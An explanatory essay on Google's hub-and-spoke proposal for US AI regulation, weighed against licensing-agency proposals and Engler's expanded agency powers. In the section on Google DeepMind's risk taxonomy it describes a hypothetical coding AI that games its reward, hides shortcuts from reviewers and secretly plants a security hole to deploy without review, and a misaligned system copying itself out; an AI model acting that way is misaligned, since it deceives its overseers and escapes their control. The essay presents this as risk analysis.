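# Google's hub-and-spoke model of AI regulation

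## What was Google's proposal an answer to?

In the hub-and-spoke model of AI regulation, a central technical body (the hub) advises existing regulators (the spokes), who make and enforce the rules. Google proposed it to the US government in June 2023 as an alternative to a new AI agency. Medical regulators would oversee AI in medicine, banking regulators would oversee AI in banks, and a federal standards institute would provide both with technical expertise.

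Google made its proposal during a debate over who should regulate AI. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a much stronger model, GPT-4, the following March. On 16 May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed at a Senate committee hearing that an agency license the most powerful AI systems, as PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023) reported. Nine days later Microsoft published *Governing AI* (2023), which also called for a new agency and licences. According to the Washington Examiner's *A ‘Department of AI’?*, the big AI companies all wanted regulation but disagreed about who should do it.

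### The request for comment

Google was responding to questions from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy. NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023), published in April, contained 34 questions for the public, with answers due by 12 June. The agency planned to use the answers for a report on AI accountability, not directly for regulation.

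Most of the questions were about how anyone outside a company can check its claim that an AI system is safe, lawful and fair. NTIA was mainly interested in audits, assessments and certifications. The agency admitted that people use these words loosely, but an assessment is often a company's review of its own system, and an audit is often an outsider's check against an accepted benchmark. NTIA wanted to know when in a system's life such checks should happen and who should pay for them. It also asked whether they could achieve much without legal standards and enforceable limits on risk.

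NTIA asked who should be in charge only near the end, in question 30. It asked whether AI policy should be "sectoral or horizontal, or some combination of the two", and which agency should enforce a federal AI law if Congress wanted one. Sectoral rules apply to one field, such as insurance, while horizontal rules apply to every field. Google's hub-and-spoke model was one of many answers to this question; NTIA (2023) counted roughly 1,447 written comments.

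### The terms of the debate

A *sector regulator* is a public agency with legal power over one field. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, decides whether a new blood-pressure pill may be sold in the United States, but it has no power over mortgages. Some of these agencies had dealt with decision-making software long before ChatGPT, so the sectoral option had some history by 2023, at least in banking and employment. NTIA pointed to the Federal Reserve, which in 2011 issued guidance to banks on the risks of relying on models and called for objective, informed people to analyze the models critically and identify their limits. It also pointed to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which in 2022 explained how disability law applies to hiring software.

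A *voluntary standard* is a published way of doing something that nobody has to follow. Paper manufacturers, for example, keep to common sizes so that their paper fits printers, but no law requires them to. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which Google named as a possible hub, is a non-regulatory agency within the Commerce Department, according to OnMSFT's *Google suggests a hub and spoke framework towards regulating AI* (2023). In January 2023 NIST published an AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary process for organisations to find and manage risks in their AI systems. A voluntary standard can become an obligation if a law, a regulator or a large customer requires it. Microsoft, for instance, suggested that governments base their purchasing rules on NIST's framework.

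A *licence* is permission that somebody needs beforehand, such as the driving test a person must pass before taking a car out alone. If an agency licensed AI, a developer would need its permission to train a model, or to release it. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for models above some threshold of capability. Plain registration is a rather different burden from licensing, because a developer only has to tell the government about the model and can then go ahead.

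Altman's threshold was meant for what people now call *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. GPT-4 was one in the spring of 2023, though the label now applies to newer models. About two months after GPT-4's release, Altman listed some of the customers who had already built it into their own work. Khan Academy, an educational charity, was testing it as a tutor. The bank Morgan Stanley used it to search wealth-management material for its financial advisers, the payments firm Stripe used it to help detect fraud, and the government of Iceland used it in its efforts to preserve Icelandic. General-purpose models are awkward for a regulator because no one sector regulator covers all of those users, and OpenAI itself is not a school, a bank or a payments firm.

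That is why the debate was largely about *upstream* and *downstream* rules. An upstream rule applies to the developer of a model, and a downstream rule applies to whoever uses the model for a particular purpose. With cars, the requirement that manufacturers fit working brakes is upstream and the speed limit is downstream. With GPT-4, a duty on OpenAI to test the model for dangerous abilities before release would be upstream, and a duty on Morgan Stanley to check what the model tells its advisers would be downstream. By Altman's account, OpenAI spent more than six months evaluating and improving GPT-4 before release. It also brought in outside experts to test it for problems such as false information and material on weapons. OpenAI presented this work as its own safety practice. An upstream rule would make such work mandatory, including for developers less willing to do it.

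NTIA recognised that problems can start at either end of the chain from developer to customer, and asked where along it accountability efforts should focus. Google favoured focusing on how AI is used. Its filing, which Newsio's *Google challenges OpenAI's calls for government A.I. czar* (2023) quoted, objected to a new agency issuing upstream rules, arguing that such rules would not adapt to the many settings in which people use AI.

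Part of the disagreement, I suspect, would have looked smaller if everyone had been talking about the same harms.

 

NTIA described the common subjects of AI audits as discrimination, privacy, whether a system works, and whether people can understand its decisions. Altman's testimony addressed some of these too, but he argued for testing more powerful models because of capabilities that could be "significantly destabilizing for public safety and national security". A regulator who is good at finding biased hiring tools may have nothing to offer against a model that helps someone build a weapon, so it makes sense to separate the kinds of harm before judging the regulators.

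### Four kinds of risk

Google's own researchers later published a way to classify AI risks. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, hopes to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI). It focuses on AGI that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The paper divides risks into mistakes, misuse, misalignment and structural risks. It classifies them by who, if anyone, intends harm, rather than by subject matter such as cyberattacks or biology, because harmful people and harmful AI systems require different remedies. The researchers intend the categories to cover harm from AI in general, including today's systems.

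A **mistake** is a case where an AI system's outputs lead fairly directly to harm that the developer did not intend and the system did not know would follow. Shah and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that runs a power grid. The agent does not know that a transmission line needs maintenance, so it overloads the line and burns it out, causing a power cut. Google DeepMind (2025) called these cases "accidents" when it announced the paper.

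**Misuse** is when a user deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, against the developer's wishes. For example, a hacker might get the system to help attack critical infrastructure. Misuse differs from a mistake because the system may be doing what its user asks.

**Misalignment** is when an AI system itself knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. In one of the paper's hypothetical scenarios, developers reward a system that writes software according to how many of its code changes are deployed, and it learns to aim for that number instead of for good code. It takes shortcuts where the human reviewers are unlikely to notice. Once the developers trust it and relax their supervision, it secretly adds a security hole that lets it deploy code without review. The researchers say that they are very unsure how likely training is to produce long-term goals of this sort.

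Shah and colleagues count an AI system as knowing the reason for a harm if that reason lies within the system or its training, where one could in principle find it. "Knowingly" in this sense does not require anything like a guilty conscience. If a system makes a joke about death to a user at a funeral without having been told about the funeral, the reason for the harm lies outside the system and the joke is a mistake.

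Under this definition, the paper counts biased lending as misalignment, though most people would call it a mistake or discrimination. Software that turns down a disproportionate number of loan applicants from minority groups may do so because part of the model reacts to the applicant's group, so the cause is inside the model. A banking supervisor could discover the bias by comparing rejection rates, without examining the model. The same supervisor would find it much harder to detect misalignment in the software-writing system, which behaves well whenever it expects a check. Shah and colleagues draw a similar line between systems with short-term goals, whose misalignment is easier to identify, and systems that pursue a long-term goal.

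**Structural risks** are harms that arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, and that changing one person's behaviour or one system's safety controls would not have prevented. For example, a society might hand more and more political and economic decisions to AI systems, each time for a sensible reason, until people have lost overall control.

A real case can belong to several of these groups at once. For instance, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it copy itself out of the developer's computers, which would be both misalignment and misuse.

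### The paper as a test

The paper came out almost two years after Google's filing, so it can't show what Google had in mind in 2023. This section uses it to test the design. Because Google's own researchers wrote it, it is hard to dismiss as a critic's list of worries. The test covers the first three kinds of risk but leaves out structural risks, which have no single culprit or product for a banking supervisor or a new AI agency to act on. The researchers also set structural risks aside, saying that they often call for new norms or institutions.

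They also leave mistakes aside, because they consider only harm severe enough to significantly damage humanity, and they think ordinary safety engineering makes mistakes on that scale very unlikely. A fatal self-driving car crash doesn't meet their threshold, since human drivers regularly have fatal crashes too, but such crashes are a road-safety regulator's main concern. A fair test of Google's design therefore has to include everyday harms as well as catastrophic ones.

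One technical claim in the paper bears directly on the choice between upstream and downstream rules. Shah and colleagues argue that misalignment is a property of the AI system itself, so that examining the model is enough to assess it, at least for specific inputs. For mistakes and misuse, one has to look at the wider setting in which people use the system. On the face of it this gives Google's design a good deal of support. Someone has to know how a hospital works to judge whether an AI system will make dangerous mistakes there, and a health regulator knows more about hospitals than a new AI agency would. But the same claim suggests that the most direct evidence of misalignment sits with the developer, upstream of every hospital and bank. (It does not follow that misalignment never shows in use. The biased loans do.)

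Misuse is harder to assign to a regulator. The setting matters, but the person misusing a general-purpose model may not belong to any regulated sector. The paper's main remedies, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its users and guarding it against theft, are also mostly for the developer to carry out. The researchers add that it is key for all frontier developers to take such measures, because an attacker can otherwise switch to the least secure system.

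A regulator that oversees how AI is used can deal with one of these risks only if evidence of the danger reaches it in time and it has legal power over somebody who can prevent the harm.

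## What exactly did Google propose in 2023 and 2024?

Google set out its design in three documents: a white paper on 19 May 2023, the comment to NTIA on 12 June 2023, and a list of seven principles on 26 June 2024. None of them is a draft law. The white paper has the most detail about what companies would have to do, but only the other two use the phrase "hub-and-spoke" and present NIST as the hub.

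### New instructions for existing regulators

Google's white paper, *A Policy Agenda for Responsible Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, came out three days after Altman's Senate testimony. Google wrote it for governments in general and gave no particular American agency a role. Most of it concerns economic growth, research and security, and the main proposals for regulation fit on a single page.

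Google wanted governments to direct sector regulators to update their oversight to cover AI. Each agency would publish detailed guidance on how the laws it already enforces apply to AI and how companies can show that their systems comply. For showing compliance, Google recommended international standards such as the ISO 42001 series, which deals with how organisations manage AI. For example, a bank that uses software to decide on loans would learn from its supervisor how the law on lending discrimination applies to the software and what evidence the supervisor would accept.

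Agencies would also have to report regularly on their "capacity gaps", meaning anything they lack that makes it hard for them to oversee AI or for companies to comply. For example, a medical regulator with no staff who can evaluate a diagnostic model would have to report that. So Google did not assume that sector regulators already understood AI. The nearest thing to a hub in the white paper is a brief mention of "centers of government expertise" in a recommendation about research funding. Google did not explain what those centres would do.

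### High risk by intended use

The white paper's firmest demands concern "high-risk AI systems". Google defined these as systems "intended for use in applications that pose a material risk" of serious harm to people or property, or of cutting people off from essential services. Such a system would need:

- documentation of its intended use, its known risks, its known inappropriate uses, and how deployers and users should manage the risks
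- a risk assessment by "independent internal or external experts"
- disclosure of the results, with protection for trade secrets
- documentation and management practices in line with the relevant standards as these develop.

Companies would face proportionate penalties for "non-compliant deployments", after a reasonable chance to fix the problem.

These demands are stricter than the "voluntary standards" that people often associate with Google's proposal, but they don't make clear who must meet them. Google wrote them as duties of the "systems", which could mean duties of the developer or of the business that deploys the system. The risk assessment is "internal", so a company's own staff could do it. Google did not specify whether the assessment must come before release, who would receive the results, or which agency would impose the penalties.

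Defining risk by intended use works well for a product with one purpose. Software for reading chest X-rays would be high-risk, and a program that recommends films would not, even if both ran on the same underlying model. The film company would avoid paperwork that doesn't make anyone safer. Google conceded that even this approach can deter innovation in the riskiest applications, which can also be the most valuable.

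The definition is much less clear for a general-purpose model such as GPT-4. If one risky expected use is enough to make a model high-risk, nearly every general-purpose model qualifies. If only the finished hospital or banking product counts as high-risk, the model's developer may have no duties. Google did not choose between these readings, although its preference for rules about use suggests the second.

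Misuse fits even worse, because a criminal who gets a chatbot to help plan a cyberattack is using it for something its developer never intended. On a literal reading, that use doesn't make the chatbot high-risk. The required documentation would cover known inappropriate uses, but only for systems that are already high-risk for another reason.

A separate recommendation does cover such cases. Google asked governments to clarify who is liable for the misuse of general-purpose and specialised AI systems, including the liability of researchers, creators, implementers and end users. It did not propose how to divide liability among them. Liability also mostly takes effect after the harm, when a victim sues, though the prospect of a lawsuit may make a developer more careful beforehand.

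### The passages on advanced AI

In the part on security near the end of the white paper, Google made three recommendations about advanced models. It called for forums and institutions where academics, companies, civil society and governments would research AI safety together. It also recommended developing strategies for *alignment*, which means making increasingly complex AI systems act according to human values and intended outcomes. Its third recommendation was to "consider thresholds (e.g., size, capability)" above which AI systems may present new kinds of risk and need "additional oversight".

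A model would cross a threshold because of its size or capabilities, regardless of its intended use. The thresholds could therefore cover the general-purpose models that the high-risk definition handles badly.

Google did not specify a size or a capability test for its thresholds. "Additional oversight" could mean anything from filing a government report to obtaining a licence. Google also did not say which body would apply the thresholds, and it is hard to see which sector regulator could, since a model's size is not specific to banking or medicine. Google did not propose a dedicated organisation for frontier models until June 2026, in *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*.

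Altman had proposed a similar idea to the Senate that same week, but with a licensing requirement. The stated positions of OpenAI and Google were therefore closer than the headlines about a "Department of AI" suggested. Both companies thought the most capable models might need extra oversight, but Google was much vaguer about what it would involve and who would provide it.

The white paper also called for "next-generation" trade controls, which are government restrictions on what companies may sell and to whom. They would apply to particular uses of AI software that governments consider security risks, and to organisations that support AI research in ways that could threaten global security. Because trade controls don't depend on any sector regulator, they would add a power that the rest of the design lacks. But they would do little about someone who misuses a model in the country where its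 developer sells it.

Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, wrote in the post that launched the white paper that some challenges might require new institutions (Walker (2023), in *A policy agenda for responsible AI progress*). But his example was a Global Forum on AI, which leading companies would form themselves. According to the white paper, the forum would develop common practices for watermarking AI-generated material, red-teaming (in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses) and similar work. It would have no legal power over companies that didn't join.

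### The comment to NTIA

Google's comment is number 1308 in docket NTIA-2023-0005. NTIA's report on the consultation, *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024), cites a "Google DeepMind Comment", so Google DeepMind appears to have supported the filing too.

In this filing, Google introduced the hub. It proposed a central agency like NIST "informing sectoral regulators overseeing AI implementation", instead of a "Department of AI". The Washington Examiner pointed out at the time that NIST could only inform regulators unless Congress gave it power to enforce rules. The rest of the model came from the white paper. The filing, as quoted in Reason's *Google Comes Out Against a 'Department of A.I.'*, recommended that sector regulators "use existing authorities to expedite governance" and, where necessary, publish updates clarifying how those authorities apply to AI.

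In an interview about the filing, Walker said a hub was necessary because the government would need technical experts who understand how the models work, OnMSFT reported. He thought NIST was well placed to take the lead. A hub could spare each agency from building all of that expertise alone.

Walker also told the interviewer that he was "not opposed" to a new regulator that would license large language models, according to Newsio, although he wanted the government to look at the technology more broadly. This was much softer than the filing's rejection of a new agency, but it was not an endorsement. That year, *Lab Statements on AI Governance* (Wei, Moulange and colleagues) reviewed public statements from three leading AI developers and found none from Google in favour of licensing or registration. The search took nine person-hours, so it could have missed one.

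Most of NTIA's questions were about audits. Google agreed that audits, assessments and certifications could give people grounds to trust an AI system, but it warned that so many factors affect a system's risks that it is difficult to evaluate them all. It therefore wanted these checks to focus on the most important risk factors and on the most likely ways for AI to significantly affect society. This account of Google's filing comes from Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, And Anthropic Respond To NTIA's Call For Accountability*.

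Wei and colleagues went further and counted Google among the supporters of independent evaluation before a model's public release, citing the filing as part of their evidence. They also found support in the filing for system cards, which explain in plain language how a developer trained and tested a system and what its risks are. Under risk-based regulation, they recorded that OpenAI wanted licensing or evaluation requirements specifically for models beyond a capability threshold, but they recorded Google's support for regulating according to risk without any such threshold.

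NTIA took up part of Google's idea. Goodman found significant agreement among the commenters on combining sector-specific accountability with some central capacity. The report recommended central capacity "whether located in existing agencies or new bodies", which did not rule out the new agency that Google opposed. Besides providing information, the centre would develop baseline requirements common to all sectors and might keep registries of high-risk AI deployments, harmful incidents and audits.

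### The seven principles

A year after the NTIA comment, Walker (2024) observed in *7 principles for getting AI regulation right* that legislators "from Connecticut to California" were proposing their own AI laws. He counted more than 600 state AI bills and wanted a national approach instead.

Walker's fifth principle was to empower existing agencies and "make every agency an AI agency". He had made the same point in The Hill's *Google global affairs chief says global alignment on AI 'going surprisingly well'* (2023). His sixth principle repeated the hub-and-spoke model, in which a centre of technical expertise "at an agency like NIST" would support the sector regulators. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, replied in its *Statement on Google's AI Principles* that it would support the model only if the hub had real regulatory authority.

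In the fourth principle, Walker argued that anything illegal without AI is also illegal with it, so legislators should find and fill gaps in existing law. For example, fraud committed with a cloned voice is still fraud, and a new offence of "AI fraud" would add little.

The second principle, "focus on outputs", was new. Walker wanted regulators to concentrate on what AI systems produce rather than try to manage fast-changing computer science. For example, an agency might penalise a company whose chatbot gives instructions for making a nerve agent, but it would not tell the company how to train the chatbot. The principle allows some checks before release, since testers can ask the chatbot for those instructions and examine its answers. Walker mentioned preventing harm as well as mitigating it, but he did not propose such a pre-release test.

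Walker's seventh principle, "strive for alignment", refers to agreement between the AI policies of different governments, not to aligning AI systems with human values. Under this heading he asked for intervention "at points of actual harm, not blanket research inhibitions". Given the contrast with research, he probably meant that regulators should intervene in the use of AI rather than in research, though the phrase could also mean that they should wait until harm has happened.

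The seven principles include neither the high-risk duties nor the thresholds for advanced models. The list is short, so these omissions are weak evidence that Google had abandoned either idea. Still, the 2024 version on its own has no special treatment for the most capable models.

### Who would do what

The table below combines the three documents.

| Who acts | When | Trigger | Power | Source |
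|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sector regulators | When somebody uses AI in their field | A law they already enforce applies | Their existing powers | All three documents |
| NIST or a similar agency | Not tied to any event | None | Advice and technical expertise | June 2023 and June 2024 |
| Legislators | When somebody finds a gap | Existing law does not adequately cover a use of AI | New legislation | June 2024 |
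| Whoever is responsible for a high-risk system | Not specified | The system's intended use carries a material risk of serious harm | None; they must document and assess the system or face penalties | May 2023 |
| Governments, through trade controls | When a company trades | A use of AI or an organisation threatens security | Restrictions on trade | May 2023 |
| No named body | When a model crosses a threshold | The model's size or capability | "Additional oversight", not specified | May 2023 |

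Sector regulators would presumably enforce the high-risk duties within their own fields. A high-risk system outside those fields would have no obvious enforcer.

### The argument for the design

Walker explained his thinking most fully in an interview with Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. As with electricity, he told Duffy, in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, there would be no single body that governs all AI, because the risks and benefits differ between banking, healthcare and transport. Together with the NTIA filing, this gives an argument with five premises:

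1. AI poses different risks in different fields.
2. To judge those risks well, a regulator has to know the field.
3. Existing sector regulators know their fields better than a new AI agency would.
4. Upstream rules from a new agency would not adapt to the many settings in which people use AI.
5. A central body can supply the technical knowledge that sector regulators lack.

Google concluded that sector regulators should oversee AI with help from a technical hub, and that the government should not create a Department of AI.

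The first three premises are convincing for most everyday uses. An error rate that is tolerable in invoice-sorting software could kill people in software that calculates drug doses, and a medical regulator is better placed to judge what error rate is acceptable. The fifth is more doubtful because it depends on regulators having the money and the will to act on the hub's advice.

Someone can agree with Google about who should regulate AI and still want strict rules. Newsio reported that Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, also opposed regulating AI separately from everything else and wanted existing agencies to keep their jurisdiction. But she thought no AI system should go into use without some kind of certification, which would depend on the system's purpose.

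Google's conclusion also requires a premise that Google did not state, that all the important risks of AI depend on the field in which people use it. Biased lending and faulty diagnosis do, but a model's ability to help somebody build a weapon does not. Electricity is an awkward comparison because, although no single agency governs everything that Americans plug in, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses the reactors that generate some of the power without needing to know how people will use it. Google's premises are a good case against one agency for all AI, but they give much less reason to oppose an agency that oversees only the most capable models and leaves hospitals and banks to their existing regulators.

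## Would a single AI agency with licensing powers do better?

The "Department of AI" that Google opposed was broader than the agency its competitors asked for. Altman and Microsoft wanted to require licences only for the most capable models, and Microsoft was content to leave banks and hospitals with their existing regulators. Two senators who took up the idea later in 2023 also wanted to require licences for some risky uses of AI. Most objections to a licensing agency apply much more strongly to the senators' version.

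### Three licensing proposals

At the Senate hearing in May 2023, Altman said he would form an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", according to Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*. The agency would make developers comply with safety standards and could revoke their licences. The law firm Pillsbury noted that senators from both parties supported a federal AI agency, including the Republican Lindsey Graham and the Democrats Richard Durbin and Cory Booker. Altman later sounded less keen. Fortune (2025) contrasted his testimony with his appearance two years later, when he asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down".

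Microsoft's blueprint was more detailed. It divided AI into layers, with applications such as a bank's lending software at the top. Microsoft wanted agencies and courts to apply existing law to these, and it quoted Google's white paper approvingly on that point. In the middle layer, a new agency would license the development and deployment of "highly capable" models. The bottom layer was the data centres where developers train and run such models, and their operators would need licences too.

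To get a model licence, a developer would have to notify the agency before a large training run, assess the model for dangerous capabilities, and have experts from inside and outside the company test it before release. Monitoring would continue after release. A data-centre operator would have to meet security requirements, and might have to report any customer whose use of computing power looked like a large training run. Those reports would help the agency find developers who had never applied for a licence.

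Microsoft admitted that it is hard to decide which models count as highly capable. It suggested starting with the computing power used in training, which is fairly easy to measure but an imperfect guide to what a model can do. It wanted to replace this measure with a test of capabilities as soon as possible.

Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published their framework in September 2023. An independent oversight body would license "sophisticated general purpose AI models (e.g. GPT-4)" and models for "high-risk situations (e.g. facial recognition)", as quoted in DailyAI's *Senators propose licensing for powerful or “high risk” AI models* (2023). As conditions of a licence, a company would have to register information about its model, submit to audits, and have programmes for risk management, data governance, testing before release and incident reporting,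 according to *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024).

Accounts differ on when a company would need the licence. DailyAI understood the framework to cover developing a model, while Guha and colleagues describe a licence to deploy one. The difference matters because a thief can steal a model that its developer never released, which is one reason researchers at OpenAI thought development might need a licence too. The senators' framework was an outline, and AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023) lists it as not enacted.

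### Sector knowledge, scarce staff and overlapping demands

Like Google, other critics of a single agency argued from sector knowledge. According to the Washington Examiner, they thought the agency would have to spread its resources thin or write rules too general to address what matters in each field. The record of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) supports them. The FDA approved its first medical device that uses AI in 1995 and had approved 950 by August 2024, according to Guha and colleagues, while a new agency would start with none of that experience.

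Supporters of licensing can accept all of this. The Center for AI Policy, for example, was happy for the Federal Aviation Administration to regulate AI-controlled aeroplanes. But it saw no good reason to split the regulation of general-purpose models among 20 agencies if the same AI can act as a therapist, an investment adviser, a pharmacist and a taxi driver. It argued that each model would have to comply with dozens of sets of rules, and that none of the 20 regulators would really understand the technology.

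Whether 20 regulators would make duplicate demands depends on what they regulate. Suppose one company sells a therapy app and another sells an assistant for pharmacists, and both products run on the same model. If a health regulator checks the app and a pharmacy regulator checks the assistant, each company answers to one agency, and the model's developer doesn't face 20 sets of demands. This is roughly what Google had in mind. Duplication starts when every agency also asks how the developer trained the model and how easily an attacker can get around its safeguards. The answers are the same for every product, so it makes sense for one body to ask. A general-purpose chatbot that its developer sells directly to the public is a harder case, because the developer could face all of the agencies at once.

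A licensing agency can cause duplication too. Guha and colleagues warn that a single licensing body may struggle to draw on other agencies' expertise without repeating their work. Under the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, for instance, a company with AI software for diagnosing cancer might need both FDA approval and a licence from the oversight body, if that body classed diagnosis as high-risk.

The shortage of technical staff also supports both sides. If the government could hire only 40 specialists and shared them equally among 20 agencies, each would get two, who could hardly evaluate a frontier model. A single team of 40 might manage it. Google's hub would also bring specialists together, though only to advise. But Microsoft pointed out that the FDA will need more AI experts to evaluate how drug companies use AI in clinical trials, and aviation regulators will need them to evaluate its use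 in aircraft development. A licensing agency would compete with those regulators for people the government already struggles to recruit and keep. The shortage is therefore a good reason to centralise only the testing of models.

### Delay

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in its response to NTIA that would-be regulators dwell on worst cases. According to Reason, R Street complained that these regulators essentially treat AI tools as "guilty until proven innocent" and want them to pass a convoluted and costly certification before sale. R Street expected AI to improve health, transport, education and financial services, and a licensing scheme would delay or prevent those benefits. Regulators can easily overlook this loss, because a patient who would have benefited from a diagnostic tool during the months of its review will probably never know.

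NTIA's *Increase Federal Government Role* (2024) reports that some commenters saw the FDA's review of medical devices before sale as a useful precedent. Such reviews can be slow. For drug applications between 1986 and 1992, Guha and colleagues cite a median review time of 2.8 years. By 2018 the median for standard applications had fallen to 10.1 months, but researchers found that the FDA may have saved the time by accepting weaker evidence. Even ten months would be a long wait in AI, since OpenAI released GPT-4 four months after ChatGPT.

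However, most of the benefits on R Street's list come from applications. Under Altman's or Microsoft's proposal, a hospital could build a new tool on a licensed model without the new agency reviewing the tool, so long as the licence permitted that kind of use. Licensing would delay new models, which could still hold up many of the benefits, because every product built on a model has to wait for it.

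### Large firms and newcomers

A regulator is *captured* when it comes to serve the companies it is supposed to regulate. Guha and colleagues count this among the dangers of licensing, and it might begin without any bad faith. In its blueprint, Microsoft promised to share its specialised knowledge to help governments decide which models need a licence and what a developer must do to get one. Governments probably needed that help, but accepting it would let the largest developers help write the conditions others must meet to compete with them.

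Sector regulators are also vulnerable to this. A banking supervisor with no engineers has to rely on what companies tell it about their models. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a summary by Guha, Lawrence and Gailmard of their work, describes "a dangerous dynamic" in which legislators depend on industry experts because only a few private companies know the risks. Any regulator would have this problem until the government could test models for itself. Capture does more damage under licensing, though, because a captured licensing agency can keep competitors out of the market.

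Licensing can keep newcomers out even when the agency is honest. AEI's *White House AI vetting proposal is bad policy* points out that established companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI can absorb the cost of compliance much more easily than start-ups can. Guha and colleagues compare AI with pharmaceuticals, where one study put the median cost of bringing a new product to market at $1.141 billion. But that figure covers all of a medicine's research and development, so it doesn't show how much was spent on meeting the regulator's requirements.

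The usual reply is that a high threshold would exempt small companies. The Center for AI Policy defended safety requirements and outside auditors with the example of a training run that uses $100 million in computing power. A company that can afford such a run can presumably afford to have the resulting model tested. Microsoft also wanted to exempt the great majority of models. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework protects newcomers less, because even a small company with a modest model would need a licence to sell facial recognition.

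A threshold doesn't help every developer who publishes models for others to download and modify. Microsoft's plan would allow a highly capable model to run only in licensed data centres, with monitoring after release. A developer who puts a model on the internet can't control where people run it, so this condition could amount to a ban on publishing any model above the threshold. Guha and colleagues see drawbacks to both allowing and restricting open access, because it makes it easier for people with bad intentions to use a model but also helps outsiders find its flaws.

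### Could a licensing agency do the job?

More fundamentally, Guha and colleagues think licensing could easily be "vertically misaligned," their term for a regulation that is a poor match for the harm it is supposed to prevent.

One difficulty for an agency would be designing the test. Engineers can design a useful crash test because they know what real crashes look like, but the developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know everything that people will do with it. Researchers describe such models as "taskless". An agency would struggle to set a standard for accuracy, since a pharmacist and a novelist need different standards. This is less of a problem for tests of dangerous capabilities, because an examiner can find out whether a model gives usable instructions for making a nerve agent without knowing which businesses will buy it. But the agency would still have to decide which capabilities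 are dangerous and how to measure them, and Guha and colleagues expect that to be hard too.

AEI doubts that a government could certify any model as safe when even its developers can't predict or eliminate its false statements. That would be a serious objection if a licence had to guarantee safety, but a driving test keeps some dangerous drivers off the road without guaranteeing that new drivers will never crash.

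The agency would also need a rule for when a developer must apply again after changing a model, since developers often change models after release and a change can affect a model's behaviour or make it easier to attack. The FDA has been trying out plans under which one approval covers limited future updates to a medical device, but not changes such as its use on a different group of patients. Guha and colleagues are unsure that this approach would suit frontier models, which have far more uses than a medical device.

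The number of models could also grow beyond what an agency can handle. As training methods improve, smaller models learn to do what only large ones could do before. A threshold based on computing power would then miss some capable models, while one based on capability would cover more and more of them. Guha and colleagues mention a company, ThirdAI, that claimed to match the performance of GPT2-XL with far less computation. GPT2-XL dates from 2019, so this is evidence that old capabilities come to need less computation, but it doesn't show that small developers can reach the frontier. An agency that wants early warning of what the newest models can do can raise the threshold as the frontier moves. But a licence meant to keep a particular capability out of criminal hands may work for only a few years.

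Developers abroad may ignore an American licence. Guha and colleagues compare licensing with export controls, where governments found software so hard to track that they turned to controlling hardware, and companies then altered their products to avoid the controls. Microsoft's data-centre licences would also target hardware, making evasion harder inside the United States, but Microsoft conceded that moving a finished model across a border is trivial.

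Finally, the danger may lie outside the model. Guha and colleagues compared what ChatGPT and Wikipedia offer a person who wants to cause a pandemic and found substantially similar pointers in both. They suggest that tighter control of laboratories and raw materials might do more good. That conclusion was sensible for the chatbots of 2023, but it doesn't settle the question for later models. Someone would have to repeat the comparison for each new generation, which requires a body that can test models.

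A licensing agency also faces legal obstacles. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, argue that the First Amendment may give a model's algorithms or outputs some protection as speech. They don't think this rules out regulation, but add that administrative law also limits what an agency may do.

These problems do not show that licensing is impossible. Guha and colleagues advise the government to improve its own understanding of the risks before it adopts a burdensome scheme, and they suggest a trial period in which companies test new products under a regulator's supervision. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, was more open to a licensing agency but also thought that the government must first define the key elements of a licence. Both are right to put this groundwork first, although waiting carries a risk if models improve faster than the government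 learns.

### New powers for old agencies

Alex Engler proposed a middle way in Brookings' *A comprehensive and distributed approach to AI regulation*. He agreed with Google that existing agencies should oversee algorithms in their own fields, but thought their powers were often too weak. For example, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission could not directly enforce discrimination law against a company that develops and sells biased hiring software. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act technically did not cover companies that sell algorithmic credit scores, even though they greatly influence who can borrow.

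Engler would give agencies two new powers. With administrative subpoenas, they could compel companies to hand over data, code, models and documents, and to answer questions about how an algorithm works. They could also write binding rules for a category of software, such as programs that rank job applicants, after designating it a "Critical Algorithmic System Classification" (CASC).

To do so, an agency would have to show that:

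- the software can put at risk people's access to health care, to opportunities such as jobs and housing, or to essential services
- it affects a large number of people (Engler suggests perhaps 500,000) or more than 25% of a particular group, such as an occupation
- it influences decisions that the agency already regulates.

For instance, an employment regulator could subpoena the makers of hiring software, study the effects of their products, and then set minimum standards for accuracy and non-discrimination. It could also give applicants the right to ask for a human decision in some cases. A company that broke the rules could face civil penalties. The rules would not cover a new kind of software until it affected enough people, which would give start-ups some room to experiment.

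Engler opposes a central regulator on practical grounds. A hiring decision usually involves both software and people, so a separate AI agency would oversee part of the decision and the employment regulator the rest. As employers automated more of the process, oversight would shift from the employment regulator to an agency without expertise in employment.

Engler acknowledged the drawbacks of his proposal. A government study of 16 federal rules found that they took four years on average to complete, and the agencies in his proposal could begin writing one only after a new kind of software was already in use. Unlike a delay in licensing, this delay leaves the product on sale, and any harm it causes continues. New powers also wouldn't give the agencies more staff. One of his suggestions for that problem is a central pool of expertise, which is similar to Google's hub.

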